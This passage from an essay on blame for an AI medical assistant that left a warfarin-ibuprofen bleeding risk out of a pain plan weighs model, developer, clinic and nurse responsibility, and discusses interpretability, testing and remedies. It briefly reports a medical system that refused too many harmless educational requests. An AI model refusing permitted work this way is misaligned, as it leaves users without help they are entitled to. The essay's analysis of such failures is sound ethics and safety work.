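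If the lens showed "bleeding" while the assistant was writing its plan, the information would have been available for reasoning and report, unlike Alessandra's belief about Sheba during the argument at the school. On Levy's account, the assistant would then have one less excuse for leaving the danger out. If a probe could detect the danger but the lens could not, the assistant's position would be more like Alessandra's.

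The study does not show that this happens in medical plans, and even if it did, that would not make the assistant responsible. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience, and they don't claim that models share the brain's whole architecture. The theory says that information circulates in loops in the brain, whereas in the model it spreads during a single pass through the layers. The lens is imperfect and mostly finds ideas that a single vocabulary item can express, so it could miss an interaction between two drugs. Levy's account requires having values of one's own to weigh information against, and a model can reason with information in its workspace without having such values.

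### Whether a model is a fit subject of blame

There are good reasons to think that a model cannot deserve blame. Blame usually calls on someone to feel guilty, make amends or change. Nobody has shown that a model can feel guilt, and it owns nothing it could use to compensate a patient. It will write an apology if the nurse complains, but it may write an equally good one for a mistake it didn't make. The complaint also doesn't change the model's weights, so the next person who asks for a similar plan may get ibuprofen again.

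It is also unclear what the nurse would be blaming. The conversation that produced the plan has ended, and the same weights are producing thousands of other answers. Developers chose the training that gave the model its dispositions. Upbringing shapes people too, but an adult can usually reflect on a bad habit and try to change it. A model could do something similar within a conversation, but it would normally begin the next one with the same habit.

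We can still hold the assistant to a standard because, as Björnsson points out, we can criticise a lack of skill without expecting guilt. A pain plan that omits a serious drug interaction is bad whatever caused the omission, and we can say so without deciding whether the assistant has beliefs or is conscious. The clinic can repair or withdraw an assistant that produces such plans. The assistant can also respond to criticism in a limited way, since it may correct the plan when the nurse mentions warfarin.

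The standard should reflect the alternatives. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, a higher rate than following any of the models. A clinic that withdrew its assistant after one mistake might leave patients worse off, especially where specialists are hard to reach. But this is a weak excuse for a mistake the clinic could easily have prevented.

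### The people who built and installed it

The developer who trained the model and the clinic that deployed it can be blamed, so we can ask whether they knew about such gaps. They may not have known about this plan, but by the end of 2025 Tang and colleagues had shown that agents often fail to act on risks they can state, and Wu and colleagues had shown that omissions cause most of the severe errors in medical advice. Good scores on medical exams did not justify confidence. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) argues that the field has put great effort into measuring accuracy and neglected harm.

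The nurse's two requests could have served as a test. A tester asks the model about an interaction directly, then asks for a plan in which it matters, and counts how often the model answers the question correctly but fails to account for the interaction in the plan. Zhao and colleagues had collected 28,781 interactions from medical websites, so material for such tests was available.

Some remedies are also easy to apply. The safety prompt in Tang and colleagues' study required no further training, and most of the benefit of their separate check came from a single round. Clinics can also use ordinary software to check a plan against a list of dangerous combinations. Alsultan, Alabdulmuhsin and AlBunyan (2025) describe a checker specifically for warfarin. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system with a compulsory check of each drug against the patient's condition. The system's short list pairs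 the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen with bleeding in the gut, but it doesn't mention warfarin, so the clinic would have to add warfarin to the list.

Even simple remedies need testing. The system in *MDIA* refused too many educational requests that merely named a drug. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a prompt that encouraged complete advice improved general models but made specialised clinical tools worse. The right remedy also depends on the cause. An instruction to check for interactions may help an assistant that fails to connect two facts, but one that identifies the danger and still goes ahead needs a separate check that can stop the plan.

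Gurnee and colleagues suggest a remedy that only developers could use. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved even without interruptions. A developer could try the same with drug interactions, though nobody knows yet whether it would work.

The nurse might be partly to blame for not catching the mistake, but that wouldn't excuse a developer or clinic that relied on the nurse to remember the warning about ibuprofen. Wu and colleagues note that developers expect doctors to review every answer and take responsibility for it. But an incomplete answer can look just like a complete one, and people can miss useful information even when it is on the screen. In Wu and colleagues' trial with 101 doctors, those using GPT-5.4 often left its good suggestions out of their own plans. The nurse had read the ibuprofen warning only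 an hour earlier and may also have failed to use it. The developer or clinic may also be legally liable. Gringras cites his own legal analysis, which argues that harmful omissions by models can create liability in tort, the area of law that compensates people for harm.

### Why nobody can test every context

A stronger defence is that nobody can test every context. Testing each of Zhao and colleagues' 28,781 interactions in ten wordings would take almost 288,000 requests, before varying the patient's age, illnesses and other medicines. When Wu and colleagues made ten versions of each of their cases by changing details that should not have affected the advice, every model did worse on them. A developer could therefore test the warfarin case with a patient who has a bad back and get a good plan, but the model could still give the nurse a bad plan for a patient with a bad knee.

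This would excuse a developer who missed a rare interaction in an unusual case. It is less convincing for ibuprofen and warfarin, two common drugs with a well-known interaction. A developer could also check every plan against the patient's medicines without having to predict which plan will go wrong. And if one plan in a hundred omitted a serious interaction, testing 300 randomly chosen plans would give the developer about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one omission.

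A sample can still miss a kind of request that nobody thought to include. If that happened here, the developer and the clinic might have a good excuse for the first patient who was given ibuprofen, but a much weaker one for the second, once the nurse had reported what happened to the first.
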